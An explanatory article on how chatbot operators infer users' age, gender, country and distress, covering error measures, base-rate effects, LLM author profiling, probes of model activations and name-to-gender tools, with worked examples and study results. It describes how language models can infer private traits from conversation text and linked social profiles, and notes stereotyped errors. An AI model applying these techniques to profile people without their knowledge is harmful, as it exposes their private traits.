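# Inferring the age, gender, location and vulnerability of chatbot users, and whether the inferences are valid for safety monitoring

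## What is inferred about chatbot users, and how error is measured

Companies that run chatbots estimate their users' age, gender and location, and whether they may be in danger. They use data such as the text of conversations, the first name on an account, the internet address of a device and the hours at which someone is active. Most of the estimates are made by a classifier, a program that assigns a case to a category and usually attaches a score. The companies use the results to describe their customers in published statistics, to put suspected minors into a restricted product, and to find people who may need help.

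A hypothetical ChatGPT account illustrates the difference between these uses. The first name on the account is Maria, and its internet address belongs to a Brazilian provider. The birth date entered makes the owner 22, but she is actually 15. Someone uses the account most weekday evenings for help with school algebra, and one night the messages turn to self-harm.

A usage study includes Maria's account. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) reports the share of messages from each self-reported age group, and from people with typically feminine or masculine first names. The study wrongly counts Maria's messages among those of young adults, but this has little effect on the published figure if few people misstate their age, or if about as many misstate it in the other direction.

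The same account also goes through age prediction, OpenAI's term for estimating from behaviour whether an account belongs to a minor. According to OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the result can move an account into a teen version of the product even if the owner gave an adult birth date. Errors about different users do not cancel out here. If the system fails to identify Maria as a minor, wrongly moving a 30-year-old teacher into the teen version does not help her.

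Anthropic runs a classifier that scans active conversations with its chatbot, Claude, and displays a banner with helplines when it detects possible suicidal thoughts. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), parents can choose to be notified if ChatGPT detects signs of acute distress in their teenager. Such alerts have to be right about one person at the time they appear.

Estimating how many items belong to a category is called quantification, and it can be accurate even when the classification of individual items is not. *Quantifying With Only Positive Training Data* (dos Reis, de Sousa and colleagues, 2020) gives a toy example with 1,500 items, of which 1,000 belong to the category of interest. The classifier misses 170 of those 1,000 and wrongly flags 170 of the other 500. It is wrong about nearly a quarter of the items, but the errors cancel and its total is exactly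 1,000. In *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes*, Fabris, Esuli and colleagues (2021) deliberately sought methods with this property. Two of their methods estimate disparities between demographic groups precisely but classify individuals poorly, which they regard as a gain for privacy. Close agreement between a company's published totals and a survey is therefore weak evidence that the label on any single account is right.

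### Declared, observed and inferred traits

Maria's birth date is a declared trait, meaning that she typed it and nobody checked it. Her internet address is an observed trait, which the company's servers record without her entering it. An age that a classifier derives from algebra homework and evening use is an inferred trait. OpenAI's *How India uses ChatGPT* distinguishes declared from inferred traits, using "declared ages" for age groups and describing a gender gap "as inferred" from first names.

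The categories overlap. An internet address is observed, but the country a company derives from it is inferred. OpenAI takes the locations for its usage maps from coarse address data and warns that they may be wrong for mobile networks, proxies and VPNs (services that route a user's traffic through a server elsewhere). A declared trait can also feed an inferred one, since ChatGPT's age prediction uses the user's stated age as one of its signals. A test that checks such a system's predictions against stated ages therefore partly compares those ages with themselves.

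Lueks, Dreyer and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies*, distinguish age verification, which uses authoritative documents, from age estimation, which uses biometric features such as a face or voice, and age inference, which uses traces of behaviour. They found no clear data on how well age inference works.

Companies infer these traits because users do not always disclose them truthfully, or at all. Minors have an obvious reason to enter an earlier birth year, and heise online's *Youth protection* pointed out that ChatGPT protections based on a typed age do nothing for teenagers who lie about it or never log in. Lueks and colleagues note that British guidance on access to pornography does not accept users simply declaring that they are over 18. OpenAI does not collect gender at all. Fabris and colleagues list the usual reasons for such gaps: some laws prohibit collecting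 sensitive attributes, privacy standards push firms to hold less data, and firms fear bad press. People in distress also often do not say so. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes cases where one conversation contains subtle signs of harmful intent and a later, separate request looks harmless without that context.

Distress is also less stable than age or gender. Gender and country usually stay the same for years, and age changes predictably, so each additional month of conversations can improve the estimate. A crisis may pass in an hour, so a label that was correct in March can be wrong by June, and a record of the user's true state is of little use without a date. For ChatGPT, OpenAI addresses this with short factual notes about earlier safety-relevant context, which the system keeps only for a limited time. OpenAI's age predictions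 also change over time, but mostly because the evidence changes rather than the user's age.

### Messages, conversations, accounts and people

A rate is hard to interpret without knowing what is being counted. A message is a single entry by the user or the chatbot. A conversation is one session of back-and-forth messages, the definition Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) use in *How People Use ChatGPT*. They collected 202,590 conversations from 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. The median participant had 60 conversations, but the mean was 162 because a minority had very many. The quarter of participants with the fewest had 15 or fewer each, little more than 2% of the total at most. Any "share of conversations" therefore mostly describes heavy users.

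OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives its estimates both as a share of users active in a given week and as a share of messages. Possible signs of psychosis or mania appear in about 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages, a sevenfold difference that comes only from the choice of unit. For suicide, the figures are 0.15% of weekly users and 0.05% of messages, but comparing them directly would be misleading because the criteria also differ. The figure for users covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while the figure for messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

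Going from a smaller unit, such as a message, to a larger one, such as a user, requires a rule, and the rule affects the result. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) assigns each user the language of the plurality of their messages, so someone who writes 60% Portuguese and 40% English counts only as a Portuguese speaker. The analysis covers active users and excludes those under 18, so any minor whom the company mistakes for an adult, such as Maria, is wrongly included in the language counts.

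A small error rate per message can also become a large error rate per account. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags one harmless message in 1,000, and a company marks an account after a single flag. If the errors were independent, about 63% of accounts with 1,000 harmless messages would be marked. Real errors probably cluster, so that a novelist writing about a suicidal character gets dozens of false flags and most people get none. Clustering would bring the share of marked accounts below 63%, but it could still be large.

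The last step, from account to person, is the hardest for companies to observe. If Maria shares her account with her mother, the account has no single true age. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions*, avoid this problem by judging one dialogue at a time. Their system must tie every clue to the current speaker, and not to the speaker's child, a quoted source or the speaker's own past. Lueks and colleagues see continuous operation as a strength of age inference, because it can detect a younger person using an account that an older one created. But OpenAI stops running age prediction on an account once its owner has verified their age, so the system would not detect a child who later borrows the account.

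### The error measures

Measuring error requires ground truth, the best available record of the true trait. For age, this may be an identity document. For gender, it is usually what people report about themselves, which Fabris and colleagues prefer to labels assigned by outsiders. People have less reason to lie to a researcher than on a sign-up form that would restrict them. No document records whether a user is in crisis, and Anthropic says that users' intentions are often ambiguous.

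Take 1,000 invented accounts, half of which belong to minors, and a classifier that flags the accounts it takes for minors'.

| | Flagged as a minor | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minors | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Adults | 50 | 450 | 500 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of minors that the classifier finds, here 450 of 500, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of adults it wrongly flags, here 50 of 500, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged accounts that belong to minors, here 450 of 500, or 90%. The base rate is the share of all accounts that belong to minors, here 50%. Precision behaves so differently below because it is calculated from both rows of the table, while recall and the false positive rate each use only one.

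The meaning of "false positive" depends on which answer counts as positive. In the table, the positive answer is "minor", so a false positive is an adult placed in the teen version. *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety* (2026) uses the opposite definition. It asks AI models whether a recorded speaker is over 13, so a false positive is a child classified as older. The study treats a false positive rate above 5% as incompatible with effective age gating. All its speakers are under 13, so it doesn't measure how often models mistake older people for children. Applying the 5% limit to false positives in ChatGPT's age prediction, as the table defines them, would limit how often adults are placed in the teen version, not how often minors are treated as adults.

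Most classifiers produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a case is flagged. A lower threshold catches more minors but also flags more adults. OpenAI acknowledges a similar tradeoff in detecting unsafe conversations, where it has to tolerate some false positives to get useful recall. A system's default when evidence is thin also works like a threshold. When OpenAI is not confident about someone's age, it defaults to the safer experience. The system of Zhang and colleagues instead returns "not a minor" when there is too little dialogue to judge, so the two systems would give opposite labels to a new user who has said little. Zhang and colleagues say that their label does not verify adulthood.

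Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. If a well-calibrated classifier gives each of 1,000 accounts a 30% chance of belonging to a minor, about 300 of them will belong to minors. That is enough for a usage study, but it doesn't help in deciding which 300 accounts to restrict.

### The effect of the base rate

Call recall *r*, the false positive rate *f* and the base rate *b*. Out of *N* accounts, *bN* belong to minors, and the classifier flags *rbN* of them. The other (1 − *b*)*N* belong to adults, and it flags *f*(1 − *b*)*N* of those. Precision is the correctly flagged accounts divided by all flagged accounts, and *N* cancels:

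precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

With *r* = 0.9, *f* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.5, this gives the 90% in the table. If only a tenth of accounts belong to minors, the same classifier applied to 1,000 accounts finds 90 of the 100 minors and wrongly flags 90 of the 900 adults. Precision falls to 50% because adults make up a larger share of the accounts, even though the classifier is just as good at telling minors from adults.

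The count of minors also becomes less accurate. In the half-and-half population, the classifier flagged 500 accounts and there were 500 minors, so the total was correct. In the new population, it flags 180 accounts when there are 100 minors. Dos Reis and colleagues show that the error of such a raw count grows linearly as the true share moves away from the one point at which false positives and false negatives cancel out.

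Zhang and colleagues tested their system on 833 dialogues by minors and 832 by adults, and report a recall of 90% and a precision of 94%, which imply a false positive rate of about 6%. If the recall and false positive rate stayed the same on a service where a tenth of dialogues came from minors, precision would fall to about 62%. They may well not stay the same, because the test dialogues are synthetic.

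Scores shift in the same way. If a score of 70% is correct in the half-and-half population, the evidence behind it favours "minor" by 7 to 3. Where adults outnumber minors nine to one, the same evidence gives odds of 7 to 27 that the user is a minor, or a probability of about 21%.

The rarer a state is, the larger the share of flagged users who are false positives. OpenAI compares this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. At that rate, if a classifier had 90% recall, about 12% of the users it flagged would be true cases with a false positive rate of 1%, and about 57% with a rate of 0.1%. The 0.15% is itself uncertain, and OpenAI warns that with events this rare, small differences in measurement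 can change the reported numbers significantly. For example, a false positive rate of 0.1% would, on its own, flag about one user in 1,000.

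## Reading age, gender and country from conversation text

A conversation can reveal its writer's traits most directly when the writer states them. If Maria writes "I'm 15 and I have a test tomorrow", a program only has to find the sentence and check that she means herself. But people seldom state their traits so plainly. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) used a language model to classify 1.24 million messages that ChatGPT users had donated. The model labeled 34.5% of the messages as containing personal information. Of those, a quarter were about jobs and education, while only about 1.5% were labeled as age and 0.3% as gender.

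Topics are a less direct clue. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) compared topics with self-reported traits in PRISM, a collection of 8,011 conversations between 1,500 recruited participants and various chatbots. Younger people talked more about looking for work, women more about recipes, and men more about AI and machine learning. These are differences between group averages, so a topic only makes a trait more or less likely. For example, algebra homework suggests that the user is a pupil, but a parent or tutor might paste in the same exercise.

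A user's language also gives clues to their country. Maria's Portuguese narrows hers down to Brazil, Portugal and a few others, and a price in reais points to Brazil. Writers also carry habits from their first language (L1) into English. According to *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026), Japanese, Chinese and Korean writers traditionally used fewer articles in English, as expected, since their first languages have none.

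A language model combines these clues with general knowledge. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a commuter who complains about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn". GPT-4 inferred that the writer came from Melbourne, where drivers make this unusual manoeuvre. A program that searches for place names would find nothing in the comment. A model with web access can also use information from outside the conversation. *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2025) showed that some models can find a person's posts on X from their username and guess their age and gender.

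To use a model this way, an operator puts a user's messages into a prompt and asks for a trait, often with a list of permitted answers. The operator doesn't need labelled examples from its own users, which saves the expense of collecting them. But the model then relies on patterns in its training data for how a typical woman or a typical Nigerian writes, and the people in that data may not resemble those who use the service.

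Users are poor judges of what their messages reveal about them. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) showed short texts to 240 people in the United States and asked which of eight traits a model could infer from the texts. Participants did only slightly better than chance. When they rewrote the texts to hide the trait, they succeeded 28% of the time.

### Author profiling before and after large language models

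Researchers were working on this problem, called author profiling, long before chatbots became popular. From 2013, a yearly competition named PAN gave teams texts, often tweets, labelled with one to three of each writer's traits, usually age and gender. The teams built classifiers using chosen features of style and vocabulary. Staab and colleagues found that GPT-4 beat all earlier approaches on the 2018 contest by a wide margin.

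In the main test, nine language models tried to infer eight traits from 5,814 comments on 520 Reddit profiles. GPT-4 did best. Its first guess was right for 85.5% of the labels overall, 97.8% for sex, 86.2% for location and 78.3% for age. After a commercial anonymisation tool had blanked out places, ages, dates and similar details in the comments, GPT-4 still got the location right about 55% of the time.

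These accuracies probably overstate how well a model would do with ordinary users. The researchers labelled the Reddit users by reading their profiles rather than asking them. They chose forums where personal details were likely to come up and kept only the labels they were at least "quite certain" of. For age, that left 120 of the 520 profiles. The 78.3% therefore measures how often GPT-4 agreed with a careful human reader about people whose posts had already revealed their age.

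### What a model's internal state contains

A chatbot may also infer its user's traits without being asked to. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, looked for such inferences in LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open model from Meta. They trained probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) as input. The training data came from conversations in which language models played users with a known age, gender, education or social status. On synthetic conversations held back from training, the probes reached 98% accuracy for age and 94% for gender.

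They then built a dashboard that displayed the probes' output during a chat and tested it with 19 people. After six turns, the probes were right about age, gender and education 78% of the time on average, well below the synthetic result, probably because the model generating the synthetic conversations was instructed to make the user's gender evident. Accuracy over all turns was 70.4% for men and 58.6% for women, but with eleven women and eight men, a few people could account for much of the gap.

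When the chatbot kept suggesting dresses to one male participant, the dashboard showed that the model had classified him as female. The probe had correctly read the model's belief, even though that belief was wrong. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) build their method on this distinction between the model's belief about a user and the user's actual traits. They also found that probes trained on sentences that state a trait outright do badly on natural conversations. These probes scored 0.98 or 0.99 on more sentences of the same kind, but only about 0.4 at recovering the model's beliefs from real chats.

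A high probe score may reflect only the words in the conversation. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) proposes comparing every probe with a floor, the accuracy achieved using simple features of the input text. If word counts predict a user's gender as well as the activations do, the probe's score is not evidence that the model has inferred anything further. Garg re-examined four influential probing studies, including one on user demographics, and found that the text itself largely explained some of the results. An ordinary text classifier is therefore worth trying before probing a model's internals if the only goal is to estimate users' traits.

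Probes are more useful for finding what might influence a chatbot's answers. *It's How You Ask* (2026) tested a small Llama model on two versions of each request, with different gender-associated wording. A probe distinguished the versions more than 96% of the time but identified the gender of the name at the end of the message only 72% of the time. The wording also changed the model's answers, while the name did not.

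Age estimates from a language model's internal values are coarse. In *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026), a predictor saw a small sample of a Qwen model's internal values, but none of the text, and estimated the ages of 300 synthetic authors with an average error of 6.6 years. Always guessing the median age gave an average error of 11.3 years. An error of 6.6 years may be tolerable in a table of age groups, but it's too large to distinguish a 16-year-old from a 19-year-old.

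### A test on 1,057 ChatGPT histories

Wang and colleagues point out that existing collections of chatbot conversations don't include users' true traits, so researchers can't use them to check inferences. To obtain this information, Zaman and Garimella paid people on the crowdwork platform Clickworker to donate their complete ChatGPT histories and fill in a survey. Their test covers 1,057 users: 456 in India, 206 in Nigeria, 205 in Brazil and 190 in Pakistan. Age bracket and country come from the survey, and gender comes from the platform's records, where the only options are male and female.

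To test what a model can infer when users don't state their traits, the researchers had Llama-3.3-70B, another open model from Meta, remove every message in which a user declared their age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity. They also removed the chatbot's replies and excluded anyone with ten or fewer messages. The same Llama model then read the remaining messages and guessed each person's age bracket, gender and country, giving two or three sentences of reasoning before each answer.

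The filter probably left more clues to country than to gender, because its instructions have no rule about where someone lives. A question about car mechanics in Lagos could pass. Zaman and Garimella say in one place that they also removed named entities, such as places and organisations, but elsewhere they describe using that step only for a separate count of disclosures, and only in English. If place names stayed in the text, they explain some of the success in identifying countries.

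The results use a measure called F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 combines precision and recall, and is always closer to the lower of the two. For women, precision was 0.76 and recall was 0.50, so F1 was about 0.6. For men, F1 was 0.84. The overall figure for gender, 0.76, is a weighted F1, which averages the groups in proportion to their size, so the 697 men count almost twice as much as the 360 women. Weighted F1 can therefore be high even when results for a small group are very poor.

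| Weighted F1 | Always guessing the largest group | Classifier trained on these donors | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Age bracket | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

The trained classifier was XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, and it used word frequencies, measures of style, topics and sentiment. For age, it scored within 0.03 of a language model with 70 billion parameters, so a company that already has reliable ages for some of its users may gain little from the larger model.

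Llama's advantage over guessing also looks smaller when measured by accuracy. It identified gender correctly for 76% of these users, while labelling everyone male would have been correct for 66%. Country is the strongest result, but the choice of countries made part of the task easy. If all the Brazilians wrote in Portuguese, a rule that labelled Portuguese writers Brazilian and everyone else Indian would score about 0.5.

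The errors fell very unevenly:

| Group | Users | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 360 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| Men | 697 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| India | 456 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Brazil | 205 | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| Nigeria | 206 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| Pakistan | 190 | 0.53 | 0.98 |
| Age 18–24 | 389 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Age 25–34 | 424 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Age 35–44 | 185 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Age 45 and over | 59 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

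The model correctly identified half of the women, about half of the Pakistanis, and none of the 59 people aged 45 or over. A usage study based on these labels would find no ChatGPT users over 44 unless it corrected for this error.

The precision of 0.98 for Pakistan would not carry over to a worldwide service, where the model might mistake people from countries such as Bangladesh or Afghanistan for Pakistanis. The sample included nobody from either country.

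### How much of a history the model needs

The model made each guess twenty times, first from the earliest 5% of a user's messages, then from 10%, and so on up to the full history. Zaman and Garimella recorded the point from which the answer stayed right. The median was 5%, the smallest portion they tried, for gender and country, and 70% for age. On average, the model needed 21% of the history for men and 37% for women.

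These figures make identification look faster than it was, because they include only users the model eventually identified correctly. They are also percentages of each user's messages, so 5% means one message for someone who wrote 20 and 100 messages for someone who wrote 2,000.

Across all users, accuracy for country rose from 59% with the first 5% of messages to 81% with the full history, while accuracy for gender rose only from 73% to 76%. A longer history should in principle improve an estimate of a stable trait, but the model recognised 46% of women from a quarter of their messages and only 50% from all of them. For Brazilians, accuracy fell from 94% to 81% over the same range, which is hard to reconcile with Zaman and Garimella's view that nothing can override Portuguese as a clue.

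The model inferred age correctly 52% of the time with 60% of the history, 43% with 65% and 53% with 70%. This drop and recovery is more likely to come from instability in the model's answers than from what users wrote in the added text. Developers of such a system should run the same history more than once to check whether the label changes.

### The stereotypes in the model's explanations

Zaman and Garimella analysed 600 of the model's written explanations and found four recurring associations. The model associated coding, Linux or finance with men, and advanced technical skill with Western countries. It associated fluent English without local expressions with the United States, and modern software or informal language with youth. For instance, it assigned younger age brackets to users over 45 who discussed 3D modelling software.

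The errors fit this account. The model labelled 165 of the 360 women as men, but only 56 of the 697 men as women. It also gave 124 answers that named a country outside the four in the study, and 113 of those were the United States or the United Kingdom.

The paper's summary somewhat overstates what these counts show when it says that the model misread about a quarter of Nigerian and half of Pakistani users, "often as American or British". Those 51 Nigerians and 89 Pakistanis total 140 people, but the model gave only 113 American or British answers for users from all four countries. The precision figure for India implies that the model also labelled around 60 people from the other three countries as Indian, many of whom may have been Pakistani.

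A model's written explanation is also weak evidence of what caused its answer. Chen and colleagues note that language models often give convincing but false descriptions of their own reasoning. A stronger test would be to change one clue at a time, for example by replacing a woman's questions about Linux with questions about something else, and check whether the guess changes.

Some of these associations may be statistically reasonable and still do harm. In PRISM, men talked more about AI and machine learning. Where most people who ask about machine learning are men, a model that relies on this association will usually be right, but it will mistake the women who ask about it for men. Similarly, Llama was not given the information that all the donors lived in four countries. The United States may be a sensible guess for fluent English with no local clues on a service with many American users,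 but here it was always wrong. Giving the model the actual mix of users might reduce such errors, but it would also make the model less likely to identify anyone from a small group.

### Search and video histories

Zaman and Garimella also had Google searches, YouTube searches and YouTube viewing records for 212 of the Indian donors. They used nearly identical prompts for each source and added several traits.

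| Weighted F1 | ChatGPT | YouTube searches | Google searches | YouTube viewing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age bracket | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Education | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Vote in 2024 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| Gender | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Religion | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Monthly income | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.51 |

Conversations gave the best results for age, education and voting, while searches gave the best results for gender, religion and income. People search for prayers and rituals by name, which makes religion easy to infer from YouTube searches. Viewing records were usually the weakest source, which Zaman and Garimella attribute to passive consumption.

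The gender scores are less impressive than they look because only 38 of the 212 donors were women, so labeling everyone male would score about 0.74. From ChatGPT conversations, the model correctly identified 53% of the women, about the same share as in the larger group. With so few people, differences of 0.01 or 0.02 between sources mean little.

The model also failed to identify any of the 18 people aged 45 or over from any of the four sources. The more likely explanation is that this model, with this prompt, hardly ever chooses the oldest bracket. If the problem were that older people write to ChatGPT in an unusually youthful way, the model would probably have identified at least some of them from their searches or viewing.

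### Newer models, dialects and second-language English

Zaman and Garimella acknowledge that the donors were younger, more comfortable with technology and more fluent in English than the general population of their countries. The youngest age bracket starts at 18, so the study doesn't test whether a model can recognise minors. It also used only one model, a compressed version of Llama-3.3-70B, which is now well behind the best available. In a preliminary check on 100 cases per trait, Llama-3.3-70B scored five or six percentage points higher than the best of three smaller models, so a stronger model might do better still.

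The closest test of a newer model had mixed results. Neplenbroek and colleagues gave Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open model, single conversations from PRISM and asked it to choose the user's traits. They compared its score, essentially the percentage of correct labels, with the score from always choosing the most common group. Kimi did better on gender (58.6 against 49.8) and English proficiency (70.4 against 58.9), slightly worse on age (50.5 against 52.8) and much worse on education (33.0 against 59.7). Like Llama, it tended to fall back on defaults, choosing "male", "18–34 years old" and "native speaker" too often.

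The two studies are hard to compare directly. Kimi guessed from one conversation at a time, while Llama had up to a user's entire history. Neplenbroek and colleagues also switched off Kimi's extended reasoning to save computing costs. About 60% of the PRISM conversations came with instructions to discuss values or something controversial, so they may leave out everyday details that reveal a user's age, gender or country. Kimi's result is more relevant to a safety system that has to judge a new user after one chat, and it suggests that age in particular is very hard to infer from so little text. It doesn't show whether newer models are better at reading long histories.

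Dialects have received less attention than topics. Neplenbroek and colleagues cite an experiment by Tonneau and colleagues in which a small Llama model had to infer users' race from dialect, names or earlier conversations. It mostly answered "White" unless the user's race was stated outright. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) tested dialect with prompts that GPT-5 nano had translated from standard American English into African American Vernacular English. A machine translation may exaggerate some features of a dialect and miss others, so good results on such text may not hold for people who speak the dialect.

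*Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* compared texts from before neural networks, before large language models and after them, and found that the English of second-language writers with different first languages had become more alike and closer to American norms. Even British English had shifted. If people increasingly write with AI assistance, a classifier that takes American-sounding English as a sign of living in the United States will probably misplace more Nigerians and Pakistanis than it did in Zaman and Garimella's test. It would also need regular retesting, because a classifier validated on older writing could become less accurate as writing changes.

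Some errors come from how the prompt is worded. Zaman and Garimella's prompts for age and gender didn't allow "unknown" as an answer, so the model had to choose a category even when a history contained no useful clue. If Maria had been in the study, the closest option for her age would have been "18–24". A prompt in *GraphProfiler* (2026) tells the model to answer "Unknown" when the texts don't support an inference, and not to guess from stereotypes.

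Models sometimes decline to infer a user's demographics when given that option. In *Evaluating Personal Information Output from Conversational Interactions in Generative AI Systems*, Seki and Tahara (2026) had 15 Japanese ChatGPT subscribers ask GPT-5.2 to profile them from their own conversations, with "Not applicable" as a permitted answer. One version of the model declined to infer gender for six of them, age for five and place of origin for seven, although all had used the paid service for more than six months. When it did infer gender or origin, the users rated more than three quarters of the answers as correct or nearly so. The sample is too small to establish an error rate, and the users rated their own profiles. But failing to classify a third or more of users would be a serious problem for a system that has to assign every account to either the adult or teen version of a product.

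## Estimating gender from names and location from internet addresses

A usage study can estimate gender and country without a person or model reading any messages. OpenAI estimates gender from the first name on an account and country from the internet address behind each request. These lookups take little computation, but they leave out or misclassify particular groups.

The name method uses a list of how many men and women have each first name. An analyst looks up the name on every account and keeps it only if nearly everyone with that name has the same gender. The published figure is the share of feminine names among those kept. For its Signals data, OpenAI keeps a name only if more than 95% of the people who have it are of one gender. In the database that *The gender gap in science* used to study scientific authors, women make up 59% of people named Robin and 7% of people named Chris.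 Both names would fail OpenAI's 95% test, although guessing that every Chris is a man would be right 93% of the time.

### From *How People Use ChatGPT* to OpenAI Signals

Chatterji, Cunningham, Deming and colleagues (2025) estimated the gender of ChatGPT users from their names in *How People Use ChatGPT*, a working paper that shares its title with Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's later study of donated conversations. They used the World Gender Name Dictionary, which covers many countries, and the US Social Security Administration's lists of popular baby names. According to *What ChatGPT Users Want*, an article about the working paper, they sorted names into masculine, feminine and indeterminate. They also matched users to job categories inside a data clean room, a restricted environment for combining datasets. Harvard University (2025) reported that the study excluded minors, but users stated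 their own ages, so it excluded only minors who gave their true age.

OpenAI estimates that up to 80% of users were male in the first weeks after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. According to its report *How people are using ChatGPT*, feminine names made up 37% of classifiable names in January 2024 and 52% in July 2025. Axios' *The ChatGPT gender gap is closing* (2025) reported this as women using ChatGPT slightly more than men, though it cautioned that names can indicate broad trends but not accurately measure use by gender. The caution is justified because the 52% excludes users whose names the researchers couldn't classify.

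OpenAI now publishes such figures regularly as OpenAI Signals, with data up to September 2026. In June 2026, it reported that people with typically feminine names accounted for most usage worldwide. In its comparison of countries, feminine names were furthest ahead in countries including Brazil, Colombia, Poland and Namibia, and masculine names were furthest ahead in Pakistan, Bangladesh, Angola, the Democratic Republic of Congo and Mali. The comparison omits any country where OpenAI can't classify the names of half or more of active users, so the figures for an included country can still leave out almost half of its active users.

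For India, OpenAI used naampy, a dataset of Indian names, and found that a little under 60% of users had typically masculine names. Differences between India and the rest of the world may therefore partly reflect the use of different name lists.

Readers of Signals can't tell how many names OpenAI dropped, because the downloadable file on gender has only two categories, masculine and feminine. OpenAI calculates the masculine share by dividing the number of messages from people with masculine names by the number from people with either kind of name. OpenAI (2026) also excludes users who have opted out of training on their data, and men and women may opt out at different rates.

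### Why some names reveal less than others

The share of names that pass such a test depends heavily on their language. *The Legibility Gap* (Wang, Cervantez and colleagues, 2026) ran the names of 4.5 million scientists through gender-guesser, a free program. The program returned a gender for around 90% of Italian, English, German and Nordic names, but for only about 10% of Thai, Indonesian, Korean and Chinese names.

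Some of that difference may come from the program's list of names. Gender-guesser returns "unknown" for any name not on the list, even if people in its country of origin would recognise it as a woman's name. Santamaría and Mihaljević (2018), in *Comparison and benchmark of name-to-gender inference services*, noted that the list had about 45,000 names and had not been updated for a decade. But Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern with three other tools, including genderize.io, a commercial service with more than a billion records.

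For Chinese names, the main problem is romanisation, the conversion of characters into Latin letters. "Wei" may stand for a character meaning "great", which is common in men's names, or for one naming a flowering plant, which is common in women's. A list of romanised names has a single entry for both. In *Who Gets Counted?*, Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026) drew 10,000 romanised given names from records of about 30 million shareholders of Chinese companies, deliberately including many ambiguous names. Always guessing the majority gender for each name would be right 79.7% of the time on average, and a larger list can't improve on that. A tool that uses US Social Security records, one of the two sources in the ChatGPT study, recognised only 3.8% of the names.

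Other names change gender between countries. Kim is typically a man's name in Denmark and a woman's in the United States, and Andrea is a man's name in Italy and a woman's in Germany. An analyst who uses an American list will count an Italian man named Andrea as a woman. A worldwide list combines men and women named Andrea, so the name may fail the 95% test, which would exclude all of them from the figures. Names also change gender over time, as *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (2024) points out, so a list compiled from decades of births may be wrong about people in their twenties.

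Sikh men and women share first names such as Harpreet. Traditionally, men have the second name Singh and women have Kaur, but a lookup that uses only first names can't use this difference. Indonesian men and women also share many names. Dwi, for example, comes from the word for "two" and can belong to a second-born son or daughter.

Errors also arise from what people type into the name field. Chinese, Korean and Japanese speakers usually put the family name first, so a program that takes the first word may look up a surname. An initial doesn't indicate gender, and Sam could be short for Samuel or Samantha. Accents can matter too. *Using genderize.io to infer the gender of first names* (Sebo, 2021) tested the service on 6,131 doctors in Switzerland. The service failed to classify 16.4% of them, but that share fell once Sebo removed the accents and kept only the first part of compound names.

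### Measured error by origin

The tools look very accurate on benchmarks with mostly European names. Santamaría and Mihaljević tested five services on 7,076 names of scientific authors. Three could keep wrong answers below 2% while assigning a gender to at least 75% of names. Predictions were least confident for names of Asian origin. *Comparative analysis of automatic gender detection from names* (Domínguez-Díaz et al., 2024) reused the data and found that ChatGPT was right more than 96% of the time, about three percentage points better than the specialised services Namsor and Gender API.

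These results probably overstate the tools' accuracy. About 61% of the names were European. The original researchers had looked people up on the web to establish their gender, but for one part of the data they searched only when the first name seemed insufficient, so the tools were partly being checked against other people's guesses from names. Domínguez-Díaz and colleagues also discarded the 1,297 people whose gender the original researchers couldn't establish, and many of those probably had the names that are hardest to classify.

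A newer benchmark avoids most of these problems by using self-reported gender. *Performance of name-to-gender inference* (Sebo, Shamsi and Wang, 2026) tested three services on 11,999 marathon finishers of 137 nationalities, half of them women. The table shows the share of runners each service misclassified or failed to classify.

| Nationality | NamSor | Gender API | genderize.io |
|---|---|---|---|
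| Europe | 0.4% | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Asia | 12.8% | 18.6% | 17.3% |
| China | 23.3% | 27.8% | 26.0% |
| Singapore | 30.0% | 40.0% | 50.0% |

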